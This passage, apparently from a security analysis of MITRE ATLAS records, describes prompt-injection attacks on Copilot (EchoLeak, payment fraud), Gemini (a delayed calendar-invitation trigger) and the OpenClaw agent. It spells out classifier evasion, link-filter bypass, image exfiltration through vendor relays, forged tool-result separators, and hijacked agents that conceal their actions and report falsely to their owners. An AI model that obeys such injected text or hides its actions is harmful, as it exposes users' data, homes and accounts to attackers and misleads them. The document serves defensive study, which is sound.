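Step 12 fits its label less well. MITRE defines AI Agent Tool Invocation as using access to an agent to invoke its tools, but Copilot would have searched anyway because the employee had asked a question. The injected instructions only changed which results it used. MITRE lists the step under Privilege Escalation, a tactic for gaining higher-level permissions, but the attacker gained none. A tester could reasonably treat this step as part of the prompt injection in step 11, in which case the finding would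 cover one fewer tactic.

An emulator also can't rely on the table for the order in which to carry out the steps. The researchers must have hidden the instructions before they sent the email, but MITRE lists that step after sending, at the point where the hiding takes effect.

### EchoLeak: stolen data without a click

Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, found a way to make Copilot send private data out of a company and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, presents it as an example of a new technique called "LLM Scope Violation", in which an outsider's text makes a model cross a trust boundary and access internal data. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) of George Washington University, who did not take part in the discovery, reconstruct the attack from Aim's publications.

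The attacker first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect injected instructions in incoming content. It would have caught an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its rules. The researchers worded their email as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through.

Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the email's instructions, and picked out the most sensitive details it could find. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the instructions had it write a web link in its answer, with the stolen details inside the address. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it caught only one of the two ways to write a link in Markdown, the formatting language that the chat window displays, so the researchers used the other.

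The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, because a chat window automatically requests images from their addresses. The content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load material, excluded the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch other addresses on request. The researchers routed the image through this service, which passed the request, with the data in it, to their server.

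The email also told Copilot not to mention it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

"Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything. The attack still works only if the employee uses Copilot and Copilot retrieves the email when answering. Reddy and Gujral's threat model assumes the employee uses Copilot occasionally.

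MITRE's record, AML.CS0059, has 12 steps.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resource Development | AML.T0065 | Write instructions that pass Microsoft's classifier |
| 2 | Resource Development | AML.T0066 | Put them in business text that Copilot is likely to retrieve |
| 3 | Resource Development | AML.T0079 | Set up a web server to receive the data |
| 4 | Initial Access | AML.T0093 | Send the email |
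| 5 | Defense Evasion | AML.T0068 | Word the email so that the recipient suspects nothing |
| 6 | Persistence | AML.T0070 | Get the email into the store that Copilot searches |
| 7 | Execution | AML.T0051.002 | Take effect when the employee uses Copilot |
| 8 | Collection | AML.T0085.000 | Gather sensitive data that the employee can access |
| 9 | Defense Evasion | AML.T0067 | Conceal the email's role and get past the link filter |
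| 10 | Exfiltration | AML.T0077 | Put the data in the address of an image that loads by itself |
| 11 | Exfiltration | AML.T0025 | Route the image request through an approved Microsoft service |
| 12 | Impact | AML.T0048 | Expose confidential business data |

Steps 10 and 11 describe a single web request, but MITRE gives it one label for the image and another for the detour through Teams. ATLAS also includes an older attack that used nearly the same method. In November 2023, the security blog Embrace the Red showed that Google's chatbot Bard could leak a user's conversation through the address of an image. Google's content security policy allowed the request because the receiving script ran on a domain that Google owned. MITRE gave that exfiltration one label, AML.T0077. A client who counted labels would therefore conclude that EchoLeak involved more exfiltration than the Bard attack, though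 both used an image and a relay on the vendor's own domain.

### The fix, the severity scores and the claim to be first

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. In Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had started repairs by April and fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The flaw became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its identifier in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild and customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

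Microsoft runs the service, so it is in a good position to know. Its customers would find the statement hard to check, because the stolen data would have left through a Microsoft address in response to an ordinary question, and Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email responsible.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak's two official CVSS scores. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Both ratings assume that an attacker can exploit it over the network without privileges or any action by the user. A tester who cites EchoLeak to justify the severity of a similar finding should say which score they are using, since a company may have to repair critical flaws sooner than high ones.

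Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data exfiltration from an AI system in production. MITRE's records make this doubtful. Besides the Bard case, ATLAS lists one from May 2023 in which Embrace the Red extracted conversations from ChatGPT, also through an image. The programmer Simon Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, 2025, a blog post with the same title as Ravia's article). EchoLeak differs from those attacks in combining internal company data with several protections that all failed in sequence. "Real-world" in Reddy and Gujral's title describes the product, and no victim is known to have lost data.

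### The same chain in terms of controls

Reddy and Gujral map EchoLeak to OWASP's lists of weaknesses and to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply. They do not use ATLAS. For example, Copilot brought an outsider's email into the same context as internal files. They label this Excessive Agency, from OWASP's list for language models, and match it to AC-6, the least-privilege control, which limits a system to the access its task requires. For the image and the Teams detour, they cite the controls on information flow (AC-4) and network boundaries (SC-7).

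MITRE's labels can help a detection team decide what to look for in the logs. AC-4 is more useful to the system's owner because it points to a rule that someone should have enforced. A finding could include both, along with the edition of each, since numbering can change between editions. Reddy and Gujral, for example, use OWASP's 2023 numbering, in which Excessive Agency was LLM08.

### What the two attacks have in common

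Five technique identifiers appear in both of MITRE's tables: AML.T0065, T0066, T0093, T0068 and T0070. They cover writing the email, sending it, disguising it and getting it into Copilot's index. Prompt injection (T0051), manipulation of trusted parts of the answer (T0067) and harm to the victim (T0048) also appear in both tables, but with different sub-techniques or with a sub-technique in only one table.

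The measured overlap depends heavily on whether sub-techniques are counted separately or folded into their parent techniques. The attacks share 5 of 21 distinct labels (24%) when sub-techniques are counted separately, and 8 of 17 (47%) when they are folded in. MITRE later looked for shared steps across several attacks in its investigation of the OpenClaw agent, and anyone making such a comparison has to choose between these methods before counting.

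Some of the difference comes from the labelling. MITRE calls the injection *Indirect* in the payment fraud and *Triggered* in EchoLeak. In both attacks, though, the instructions take effect when an employee's question leads Copilot to retrieve the email. The *Triggered* label would be more useful if MITRE reserved it for attacks that wait for a later user message, such as SafeBreach's calendar-invitation attack on Google Gemini. MITRE added the two Copilot cases to ATLAS more than 15 months apart, which may explain the inconsistency.

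The two attacks also use quite different procedures for the same technique, LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068). In the payment fraud, the researchers hid the instructions from the recipient, whereas the EchoLeak email had them in plain view, worded like routine business. A mail filter that searched for invisible text might catch the fraud but would miss EchoLeak. A company that has tested its defences against only one of these emails shouldn't mark T0068 as covered.

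The attacks have little in common after Copilot reads the email. The fraud feeds Copilot false information without extracting any data, and the attacker profits only if an employee believes the answer and makes a payment. In EchoLeak, the data leaves as soon as the answer appears on the screen, before the employee decides anything.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make this kind of data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. EchoLeak needs all three, so a defender can prevent it by removing any one of them. The payment fraud needs only the malicious text and a trusting employee, so a company that blocked every way to send data out could still pay the wrong account.

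### Where a defender could have stopped each attack

The first six of the fraud's 14 steps and the first three of EchoLeak's 12 are preparations that take place mostly out of the company's sight. A company that scored its detection against every step would lose points for events it could not have logged. Its first real opportunity to detect either attack comes when the email arrives.

| Defence | Payment fraud | EchoLeak |
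|---|---|---|
| Keep email from outside senders out of Copilot's context | Stops it | Stops it |
| Scan incoming email for injected instructions | Might stop it | Failed |
| Remove outside links and images from answers | No effect | Stops the theft |
| Take the Teams relay off the list of approved image sources | No effect | Stops the automatic theft, but a link could still work if clicked |
| Show the employee who sent each source | Might alert the employee | Too late, because the data has already left |
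| Confirm new bank details by phone, using a known number | Stops the payment | No effect |

Only the first defence stops both attacks, but it also limits the assistant the most. An assistant that cannot read email from outside the company cannot summarise a client's complaint or find a supplier's delivery date. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages in certain contexts, and they accept that such limits reduce what Copilot can do.

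They also suggest a milder version, in which the application wraps outside text in tags and tells the model never to follow commands between them. Copilot can still use the email this way. Tagging should reduce how often attacks succeed, but unlike exclusion, it cannot guarantee that they fail, because the tags are just more tokens in the model's input.

The defences against data theft are more reliable because ordinary software can enforce them. A program that deletes every external image from an answer works the same way whatever the email contains. Aim Security warns that existing public AI guardrails do not mitigate scope violations and that AI applications need new types of protection. The company sells protection for AI systems, so it has a reason to stress the need for something new. Its warning is fair for the classifier, but the link filter and the list of approved sites, which also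 failed, are standard parts of web security, and Microsoft could have made both stricter without any new type of product.

The best defence against the fraud is to confirm any change of bank details by phone. Many companies already do this, having long received emails with false bank details that pretend to come from a supplier. It also works when the false details come from Copilot, as long as the accounts department checks Copilot's answers the same way. A test that stopped when Copilot gave the wrong account would not check this control. With the client's agreement, the testers could use a dummy supplier and see whether anyone calls to confirm.

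Detection also depends on where the data leaves from. In EchoLeak, the employee's own application requests the image, so the company's network logs could contain a trace of it, though only as a visit to a Teams address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email made Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent connected to the victim's Gmail account, collect data from the inbox and send it to the attacker's web address. The agent sent the request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might record nothing. The provider fixed the flaw in early August 2025, after a report in June, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims. To detect this kind of theft, a company needs logs from the AI provider, and it should check whether it can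 get them before commissioning a test.

### How Zenity's research entered ATLAS

The payment fraud matches its ATLAS labels closely. MITRE created nine of the 14 entries on March 12, 2025, including those for retrieval content, false document extracts, separators and citations, and created the record of the case two days later. It therefore probably drew on this exercise when writing several of them. If so, the close match is poor evidence that the catalogue can describe new attacks. EchoLeak is a better test because a different firm discovered it, and MITRE could label nearly all of it with existing entries.

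Zenity's largest documented contribution came in the autumn of 2025. Its researchers had presented attacks on agents at conferences such as Black Hat, and Zenity combined this work with other published research in an open-source catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix. MITRE and Zenity then adapted parts of the matrix for ATLAS. The result was seven techniques and seven sub-techniques, the first in ATLAS to focus on agents:

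- **AI Agent Context Poisoning** changes an agent's later behaviour by planting instructions in its long-term memory or in a conversation thread (two sub-techniques).
- **Modify AI Agent Configuration** changes the settings files that one or more agents share.
- **Discover AI Agent Configuration** finds out what an agent knows, which tools it has, and which events activate it (three sub-techniques).
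- **RAG Credential Harvesting** looks for passwords and keys in the documents that an assistant can search.
- **Credentials from AI Agent Configuration** takes them from the agent's own settings.
- **Data from AI Services** collects private data through an assistant's document store or tools (two sub-techniques).
- **Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation** sends data out through something the agent is allowed to do, such as writing an email.

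None of the 14 appears in MITRE's record of Zenity's own 2024 exercise. One does appear in EchoLeak, where the sub-technique for document stores labels the step in which Copilot gathers data. Before it was added, a tester could have labelled the injection and the image, but ATLAS had no specific entry for an assistant that collects a company's documents for an attacker.

Zenity contributed to five more techniques in the first ATLAS update of 2026. One of them, AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), covers web pages designed to lure an agent into clicking or copying something harmful. Zenity also helped with a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through an OpenAI API. That case study relied on research that was already public, so Zenity has contributed write-ups of existing findings to ATLAS as well as new attacks.

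### A vendor that helps write the catalogue

Zenity has a commercial interest in these entries because it sells products that monitor and protect agents. It tells security managers that alignment with ATLAS is becoming a "procurement signal", and that buyers increasingly check whether vendors link their alerts to ATLAS techniques. It also suggests that a company can judge its maturity partly by the percentage of relevant techniques its monitoring covers. Each new agent technique lowers that percentage for a company that doesn't monitor its agents.

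The entries may still be right. Firms that attack products like Copilot for a living are well placed to discover flaws such as its indexing of unopened email. MITRE also relies on reports from security companies for much of what ATT&CK records about attackers. If it accepted techniques only from sources with no commercial interest, it would wait longer for most of them, and defenders would have no common names for the attacks in the meantime.

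One way to check for bias is to see whether the entries are useful for attacks that Zenity did not find, and several are. MITRE used the exfiltration technique to classify a case in which someone published a malicious copy of an email tool for agents that secretly forwarded every outgoing message to them. It classified an experiment by the security firm Check Point the same way, in which malware sent data out through public AI assistants. Zenity gives only a hypothetical example of AI Agent Clickbait, but ATLAS includes a demonstration by Embrace the Red in which a web page got Anthropic's Claude, which was operating a computer, to open a command line and run the researcher's command.

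A technique that is useful for describing an attack is not necessarily common. In the July 2026 data, MITRE grades context poisoning, changes to an agent's configuration and both credential techniques as *demonstrated*, one level below use by real attackers. A coverage percentage gives these techniques the same weight as phishing, so a company that relies on it may, before dealing with the attacks criminals use every day, spend money defending against ones that only researchers have carried out.

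MITRE's role as editor gives some protection against a vendor's influence, because it doesn't adopt every term a vendor proposes. Its record of EchoLeak, for example, describes the attack without using Aim's term "LLM Scope Violation". But an entry's wording doesn't show why MITRE included a technique, or whether it gave several entries to a subject that needed only one.

Buyers can protect themselves by asking vendors for a demonstration instead of a coverage percentage. A vendor that claims to cover AML.T0070 and AML.T0077 should be able to send a harmless version of each Copilot email to a test mailbox, ask the assistant a question, and show which step raised an alert.

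## SafeBreach's calendar-invitation attack on Google Gemini

SafeBreach sells breach-and-attack simulation, software that repeatedly runs known attacks against a client's defences and records which ones get through. Its staff also look for new attacks by hand. One of these, which the company developed with two university researchers and published in August 2025, targets Gemini, Google's AI assistant. As with the email attacks on Copilot, an outsider sends text that the assistant reads later. Here, though, the instructions in the text take effect only after Gemini has read them and the user replies with something harmless, such as "thanks". Gemini might then delete an appointment or open the windows of the user's home.

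MITRE added the attack to ATLAS on July 31, 2026, as an exercise (AML.CS0063), and credits it to the SafeBreach Research Team. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) gives the fullest account. Of the three researchers, only Yair works at SafeBreach.

### From the invitation to "thanks"

Gemini has a central model, the orchestrator, which plans how to meet a request and calls on specialised agents for services such as Google Calendar, Gmail and smart-home devices. Each agent returns only its output to the orchestrator and does not share its working material.

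The attacker sends a meeting invitation with instructions in the title. When the user asks about upcoming events, the calendar agent fetches the titles and passes them to the orchestrator. The attacker's title starts with text that imitates the end of the calendar data, so the orchestrator may treat the rest as instructions instead of the name of a meeting. These instructions tell Gemini to wait for a certain word and then act. The user may not see the title, because Gemini can hide part of a long list of events behind a "Show more" button.

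MITRE divides this common part of the attack into eight steps.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | AML.T0006 | Probe Gemini to learn how it selects and runs its agents |
| 2 | Discovery | AML.T0084 | List the agents, tools and connected services |
| 3 | Resource Development | AML.T0065 | Write instructions that suit those tools |
| 4 | Initial Access | AML.T0093 | Send the invitation |
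| 5 | Execution | AML.T0051.001 | Get the title into Gemini's context when the user asks about events |
| 6 | Persistence | AML.T0080.001 | Keep the instructions in the conversation |
| 7 | Defense Evasion | AML.T0094 | Hold the action back until a later message |
| 8 | Execution | AML.T0051.002 | Act when the user replies |

The attacker needs to know only the victim's email address, but the invitation has to reach the victim's calendar. Users can let Google add invitations to their calendar from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting, though they give no figures. They add that the known-senders setting would not stop a spouse or boss who wanted to track the victim.

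Unlike EchoLeak, which is a zero-click attack, this one requires the victim to ask Gemini about events. The researchers call it "1/2-click" because, they argue, people check their meetings several times a day anyway.

### Why the delay matters

Google allowed only the orchestrator to start an agent, so a compromised calendar agent could not call the smart-home agent directly. But the calendar agent could still pass text to the orchestrator, and that text stayed in the conversation. When the user said "thanks", the orchestrator read the conversation again, found what looked like a standing request to open the windows, and called the smart-home agent.

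The delay therefore moves the harmful action out of the turn in which Gemini fetched outside material. A rule that checks only that turn detects an ordinary calendar lookup, and the only new input in the next turn is a polite word from the user.

Embrace the Red had used the same trick against Gemini in February 2024 (AML.CS0038). The researcher sent a long email containing instructions, and the victim asked Gemini to summarise it. When the victim sent another message, Gemini searched the victim's Google Drive for a document about cats and put its text into the chat. According to MITRE, the researcher delayed the search to get round controls on automatic tool use. The document appeared only in the victim's chat, and MITRE's record has no exfiltration step.

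The technique labels for all six steps in that record appear again in the record of the calendar attack. The later team used the trick to reach far more tools, including phone apps and household devices. The trick still worked a year after the first demonstration, which suggests that Google had not dealt with the general weakness.

MITRE labels the trigger differently in the two Gemini records. It labels the calendar attack *Indirect* when Gemini reads the invitation and *Triggered* when the user replies. In Embrace the Red's earlier attack, the trigger also came after Gemini read the instructions, but MITRE used only the *Indirect* label. Searching ATLAS for triggered injections would therefore miss that attack but find EchoLeak, which had no such delay. AML.T0094, the label for delayed instructions, is a better search term because both Gemini records include it.

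The delay also makes the attack harder to automate as a test, because nothing happens until someone has written to Gemini twice. Software that only sent the invitation and looked for an alert would find nothing. A scripted playbook would have to send the invitation, ask Gemini about events, reply, and check whether the appointment or the window had changed.

### Six endings

After the eight common steps, the attack can end in six ways. MITRE gives each ending two steps of its own. The table also lists Nassi and colleagues' risk ratings, on a scale from very low to critical.

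| What Gemini does | Labels | Researchers' risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Abuses the user, or keeps promoting a product | AML.T0054, AML.T0048.003 | High for abuse, medium for promotion |
| Deletes a calendar event | AML.T0053, AML.T0101 | Medium |
| Opens windows, starts a boiler or switches lights | AML.T0053, AML.T0048.003 | Critical for windows, high for the others |
| Opens the attacker's web page, which starts a download and reveals the user's approximate location | AML.T0053, AML.T0025 | Medium for the download, high for the location |
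| Joins the attacker's Zoom meeting and streams video of the user | AML.T0053, AML.T0048.003 | Critical |
| Sends event titles or email subjects to the attacker | AML.T0085.001, AML.T0086 | Very high for events, critical for email |

The attacks that opened phone apps worked only on Android, because they relied on Android's permission for the assistant to start other apps. To steal event titles, the researchers used two invitations. One made Gemini write a web address containing the titles, and the other made it open that address when the user said "thanks". The attacker's server then recorded the request, which contained the titles of six meetings.

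MITRE's data file links all 20 steps in a single line, even though these endings are alternatives, so the attacker appears to abuse the user, then delete an appointment, then open the windows. Any one attack needs only ten steps. An emulator that followed the links would build a much longer attack than anyone carried out, and a defender might wrongly conclude that protecting the calendar from deletion also protects the windows. The format allows branches, which MITRE uses in its record of a later attack on ChatGPT (AML.CS0066).

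Some of the labels are too broad to be useful on their own. AML.T0048.003, which covers harm to users, applies to an unwanted advertisement, an open window and a secret video stream. The researchers rated these outcomes from medium to critical, so a client who received only the label would not know which problem to fix first. The jailbreak label (AML.T0054) fits the abuse, which Gemini's safety training should prevent, but not the advertisement, which is ordinary text in the wrong place.

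The labels also separate nearly identical actions. In both the location attack and the data theft, Gemini opens the attacker's address in the phone's browser. MITRE calls this tool invocation (AML.T0053) when the address is plain and exfiltration through a tool (AML.T0086) when it contains stolen text. The distinction is reasonable, but a detection team could use the same log entry to detect both.

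Four of the 15 distinct labels in the record (AML.T0080.001, AML.T0084, AML.T0085.001 and AML.T0086) come from Zenity's work on agents, although Zenity did not discover this attack.

### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for car cybersecurity. They score each scenario for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage, and use the worst of the four scores as its impact. They then score six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and average them to get the likelihood. A matrix combines impact and likelihood into a rating.

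Nearly all the scenarios have the same likelihood score, 2.5, which is the average of six ratings. The attacker needs a laptop (3), a computer science graduate's skills (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day of preparation (3), and the victim only has to do something routine (2). Any score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Phishing scores lower because the victim also has to type in personal details.

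The researchers rate four of the 14 scenarios critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the 14, or 71%, are therefore high or above. The paper gives 73%, probably because its table has 15 columns, two of them for the video attack.

Three of the 14 scenarios have weaker evidence than the others. For disinformation through Gemini's long-term memory, the researchers cite a 2025 Embrace the Red post rather than demonstrating the attack themselves. For phishing and a worm that spreads by email, they base their case on what their other attacks could do. MITRE's record omits all three scenarios, as does the list of outcomes on Nassi, Cohen and Yair's project website. Excluding them hardly changes the overall result, since 8 of the remaining 11 scenarios rate high or above.

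The result also holds if the likelihood scores are somewhat generous, since the same ten scenarios would still be high or above with four points taken off the likelihood total of 15. A more serious problem is that none of the six factors covers how often the attack works. The researchers report no success rates, so an attack rated "very likely" is easy to attempt but may still fail most of the time.

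Individual ratings depend on the choice of worst case. The researchers rate the attack on the windows as critical because someone outside could photograph the user at home. They rate the danger of burglary one level lower, as severe, and the overall rating would be very high if it were based on burglary alone. They rate email theft as critical because messages can contain sensitive information, although the attack took only subject lines.

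### Defences and Google's response

The researchers propose several defences that Google could build into Gemini:

- Keep the agents' contexts separate, and limit how many agents or tools one request can start.
- Check the agents' inputs and outputs with simple rules, for example for offensive words or for the symbol that calls an agent.
- Require the user's confirmation for actions that follow the use of outside data.
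- Work out what Gemini would do with and without the outside data, and ask the user if the two differ.

The comparison in the last item fits this attack. A user who says "thanks" would not normally expect the boiler to start, and without the invitation nothing would prompt Gemini to start it.

With these defences in place, the researchers lower every rating to medium or below. They assume that an attacker would now need a cluster of GPUs, expert knowledge, details of how the defences work and months of preparation. They did not build and attack the defences, so these scores are estimates. The new average is 7/6, or 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point would return the most damaging attacks to a high rating. The assumptions are surprising in a paper meant to refute the belief that attacks on AI products require expensive equipment and specialist skills.

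The researchers reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a June statement to them, Google said it had made users confirm sensitive actions more often, improved its handling of suspicious links, and deployed classifiers to detect injected instructions. It had rerun the original prompts along with many variations, and it said the protections had reached all users before the attack became public.

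Confirmation is probably the most useful of these measures against a delayed attack because it applies when Gemini is about to act, regardless of which turn the instructions arrived in. But it depends on the user reading the request, and it cannot stop an abusive reply, which Gemini can produce without using a tool. Google tested its changes internally and published no attack success rates from before or after, so outsiders cannot tell how much the changes helped. The statement also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on their own accounts in Google's live product.

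### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain describes an intrusion as a sequence of stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Brodt, Feldman, Nassi and the security writer Bruce Schneier propose a seven-stage chain for "promptware", their name for prompts that behave like malware. The table compares these stages with MITRE's labels for the calendar attack.

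| Stage | In the calendar attack | In MITRE's record |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | The invitation arrives, and its title enters Gemini's context | Initial Access, then Execution |
| Privilege Escalation | The delay gets round the limits on starting agents | Defense Evasion |
| Reconnaissance | None | Reconnaissance and Discovery, before the attack |
| Persistence | The invitation stays in the calendar | Persistence, but in the conversation |
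| Command and Control | None | None |
| Lateral Movement | Control spreads from the calendar agent to other agents and apps | Privilege Escalation |
| Actions on Objective | Gemini opens the windows, streams video and so on | Impact or Exfiltration |

MITRE's case studies also put their steps in order, but much of that order is lost when a client receives a list of techniques or a coloured matrix. In such a list, AML.T0053 shows only that Gemini used a tool. The Lateral Movement stage also shows that an attacker who had reached only the calendar could go on to control the house. It points to a specific repair, strengthening the separation between agents. ATLAS could record this too, since it allows AML.T0053 under its own Lateral Movement tactic, but MITRE chose Privilege Escalation here.

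The kill chain also specifies which stages depend on others. Command and Control, in which the attacker sends new orders to a compromised assistant, requires persistence and an assistant that fetches untrusted text from the internet. The other stages do not require Command and Control. In the calendar attack, the attacker cannot change the orders after sending the invitation. A tester who sees persistence in one row and a gap at Command and Control can next test whether the invitation can make Gemini fetch new instructions from a web page. Researchers did this to ChatGPT in October 2024 by planting a memory that told it to keep checking a GitHub page for commands.

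The two accounts of persistence require different fixes. MITRE's label refers to the current conversation, which the user can end by starting a new one, while Brodt and colleagues refer to the calendar, where the invitation remains until someone deletes it. A response team that relied only on MITRE's label might close the chat but leave the invitation in place, so the attack could work again the next time the user asked about meetings.

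Other parts of the attack fit the chain poorly. Brodt and colleagues equate Privilege Escalation with jailbreaking, but Gemini routinely opens windows for its owner. They list the delay under this stage in their table but discuss it in the text as a form of evasion during Initial Access. The table's placement is defensible because the delay did get round a restriction on the agents. But they also accept that an injection may need no jailbreak if it asks for something the model would normally do.

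Reconnaissance comes third in the chain because the prompt itself carries it out after reaching the model. The SafeBreach team also studied Gemini before writing the invitation, but the chain has no stage for this earlier work, which MITRE covers in two steps. Nor does it have a stage for the user's "thanks", which the attack needs in order to run. A client who combines the two frameworks should watch for these differences, since both use the names Reconnaissance, Persistence and Privilege Escalation.

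Brodt and colleagues say attackers can skip or merge stages, and they describe the chain as an aid to thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy. Even so, they use the number of stages to argue that attacks have become more complex. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. In their abstract they report that at least 21 of these crossed four or more stages, but in their introduction they report at least 15. Their table supports the higher figure, but it marks Reconnaissance in only one case and Command and Control in two, so the stages in most attacks come from the other five.

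The count also depends on how freely they fill in the table. For EchoLeak, the table lists the automatic mixing of retrieved material as Privilege Escalation, but Copilot normally works this way, so the attacker didn't bypass anything at that stage. The entry for GeminiJack, an attack on Google's enterprise version of Gemini, has the same problem. Without those entries, each attack has three stages instead of four.

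The number of stages also doesn't measure how much damage an attack can do. The calendar attack has five stages, one more than an attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that let an outsider run code on a programmer's machine. A company deciding which to fix first would learn more from what each attacker could ultimately do.

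## MITRE's investigation of the OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install themselves, can run commands on its owner's computer, whereas an attacker who hijacks Gemini through a calendar invitation can use only the tools that Google has connected to it. Between January 25 and February 3, 2026, researchers demonstrated four ways to take over or misuse OpenClaw. MITRE added all four to ATLAS as exercises on February 6. Three days later, MITRE (2026) compared them in a short report to find recurring techniques that defenders should deal with first.

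### An assistant with a command line

The owner writes to OpenClaw through a chat app such as Telegram, WhatsApp or Signal. According to the security firm Resecurity, a program called the gateway receives the message and passes it on inside the system, where a language model works out what to do. The model can be commercial, such as GPT or Claude, or open. The agent can then read and write files, control a browser, and use email and other services.

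Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, launched OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot. According to Kasabji's *The OpenClaw security crisis*, it became Moltbot and then OpenClaw within four days, after trademark pressure from Anthropic. MITRE's records use both Clawdbot and OpenClaw for the same program. By early February, more than 145,000 people had starred (bookmarked) it on GitHub.

*OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (Beardslee, 2026) lists the features that made OpenClaw risky: full access to the command line, passwords and keys stored in plain text, lasting memory, and unvetted add-ons. An attacker who controlled the agent could run programs, log in to the owner's accounts and send messages in the owner's name. Microsoft and Google could fix Copilot and Gemini on their own servers, but each OpenClaw owner was responsible for setting up and updating a separate copy.

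### Hundreds of open control panels

On January 25, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for the title of Clawdbot's control page and found hundreds of results. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported two days later that these were live administrative panels. Some had no login. On others, O'Reilly could get past the login because the owner had misconfigured a proxy, a server that relays traffic to the program.

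According to MITRE's record (AML.CS0048), he then opened the configuration file, visible in the panel. Across several installations, he found keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram and Slack credentials, and links for connecting a new device to a Signal account. When he typed requests into the agent's chat window, it showed him its system prompt and more secrets. In at least one case, it also ran commands as root, the account with full rights, inside the container that isolated it from the rest of the machine.

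MITRE divides the exercise into ten steps, but O'Reilly did not carry out the last three, which cover what he could have done next, such as downloading private conversations and impersonating the owner.

### A poisoned skill

A day later, O'Reilly published a malicious "skill" on ClawdHub, a site where people share add-ons for agents. A skill is a set of files with instructions for a particular task. His was called "What Would Elon Do?", and one of its files contained an instruction to run a command that contacted his server. ClawdHub did not display all of a skill's files, so people could not easily check the skill before downloading it.

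O'Reilly used a script to inflate the skill's download count, which passed 4,000 within an hour. He recorded only 16 users who downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours (AML.CS0049). MITRE's word "exercise" fits his intentions, since he used his access only to warn these users, but they had not agreed to take part in a test.

The agent asked for confirmation before it ran the command. MITRE attributes the users' approval to the name of O'Reilly's server, which resembled ClawdHub's. Human approval of an agent's actions is one of the defences MITRE recommends in its February report, but this case shows that it helps only if the user can recognise a bad request.

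MITRE identifies the agent that ran the skill as Clawdbot in its summary, but as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the steps. The exercise is therefore better evidence about the risks of shared skills than about OpenClaw in particular.

### One click on a link

The security firm DepthFirst found a way to run commands on an owner's computer after a single click (AML.CS0050). The link opened a web page containing a script, and the attack finished within milliseconds:

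1. The script opened the owner's OpenClaw control page in a background window and gave it the address of the attacker's server as its gateway. The control page connected without checking the address and sent the server its access token, a string that works like a password.
2. The real gateway accepted connections only from the owner's own machine. The script was running in a browser on that machine, so it could connect. Security specialists call this cross-site WebSocket hijacking.
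3. The script logged in with the stolen token and turned off the setting that made OpenClaw ask before running dangerous commands.
4. It changed another setting so that commands ran directly on the computer instead of inside the container, and then ran one.

The flaw is CVE-2026-25253. According to an advertisement for KELA's threat report *OpenClaw or OpenFlaw?*, the company's investigators followed underground chatter and found active exploitation. KELA sells this kind of intelligence, and MITRE's record contains only DepthFirst's demonstration.

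### A web page that takes over the agent

HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, attacked the model itself (AML.CS0051). Its researchers learned from OpenClaw's public code which markers separate a tool's result from the user's messages and the model's reasoning. They then put up a web page under a name that appeared to belong to OpenClaw.

When the owner asked for a summary of the page, OpenClaw fetched it. Part of the text was written to look like the end of the fetched page, followed by a user message asking the agent to run an installation script. More text imitated the model's own reasoning that the script was safe, and OpenClaw ran the script.

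The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt. Whenever the owner greeted the agent, it would then fetch a list of tasks from the researchers' server and carry them out, reporting only that it had completed the scheduled tasks. The instructions also applied to new conversations, so closing the current one would not stop this.

The researchers could change the task list at any time. In Brodt and colleagues' kill chain, they had both Persistence and Command and Control. The calendar attack on Gemini lacked Command and Control. But the owner still had to ask OpenClaw to read the page, and MITRE doesn't report how often the model followed the page's instructions.

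### Web flaws and failures of the model

The four exercises depend on the language model to very different degrees.

| Exercise | Ordinary flaws | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
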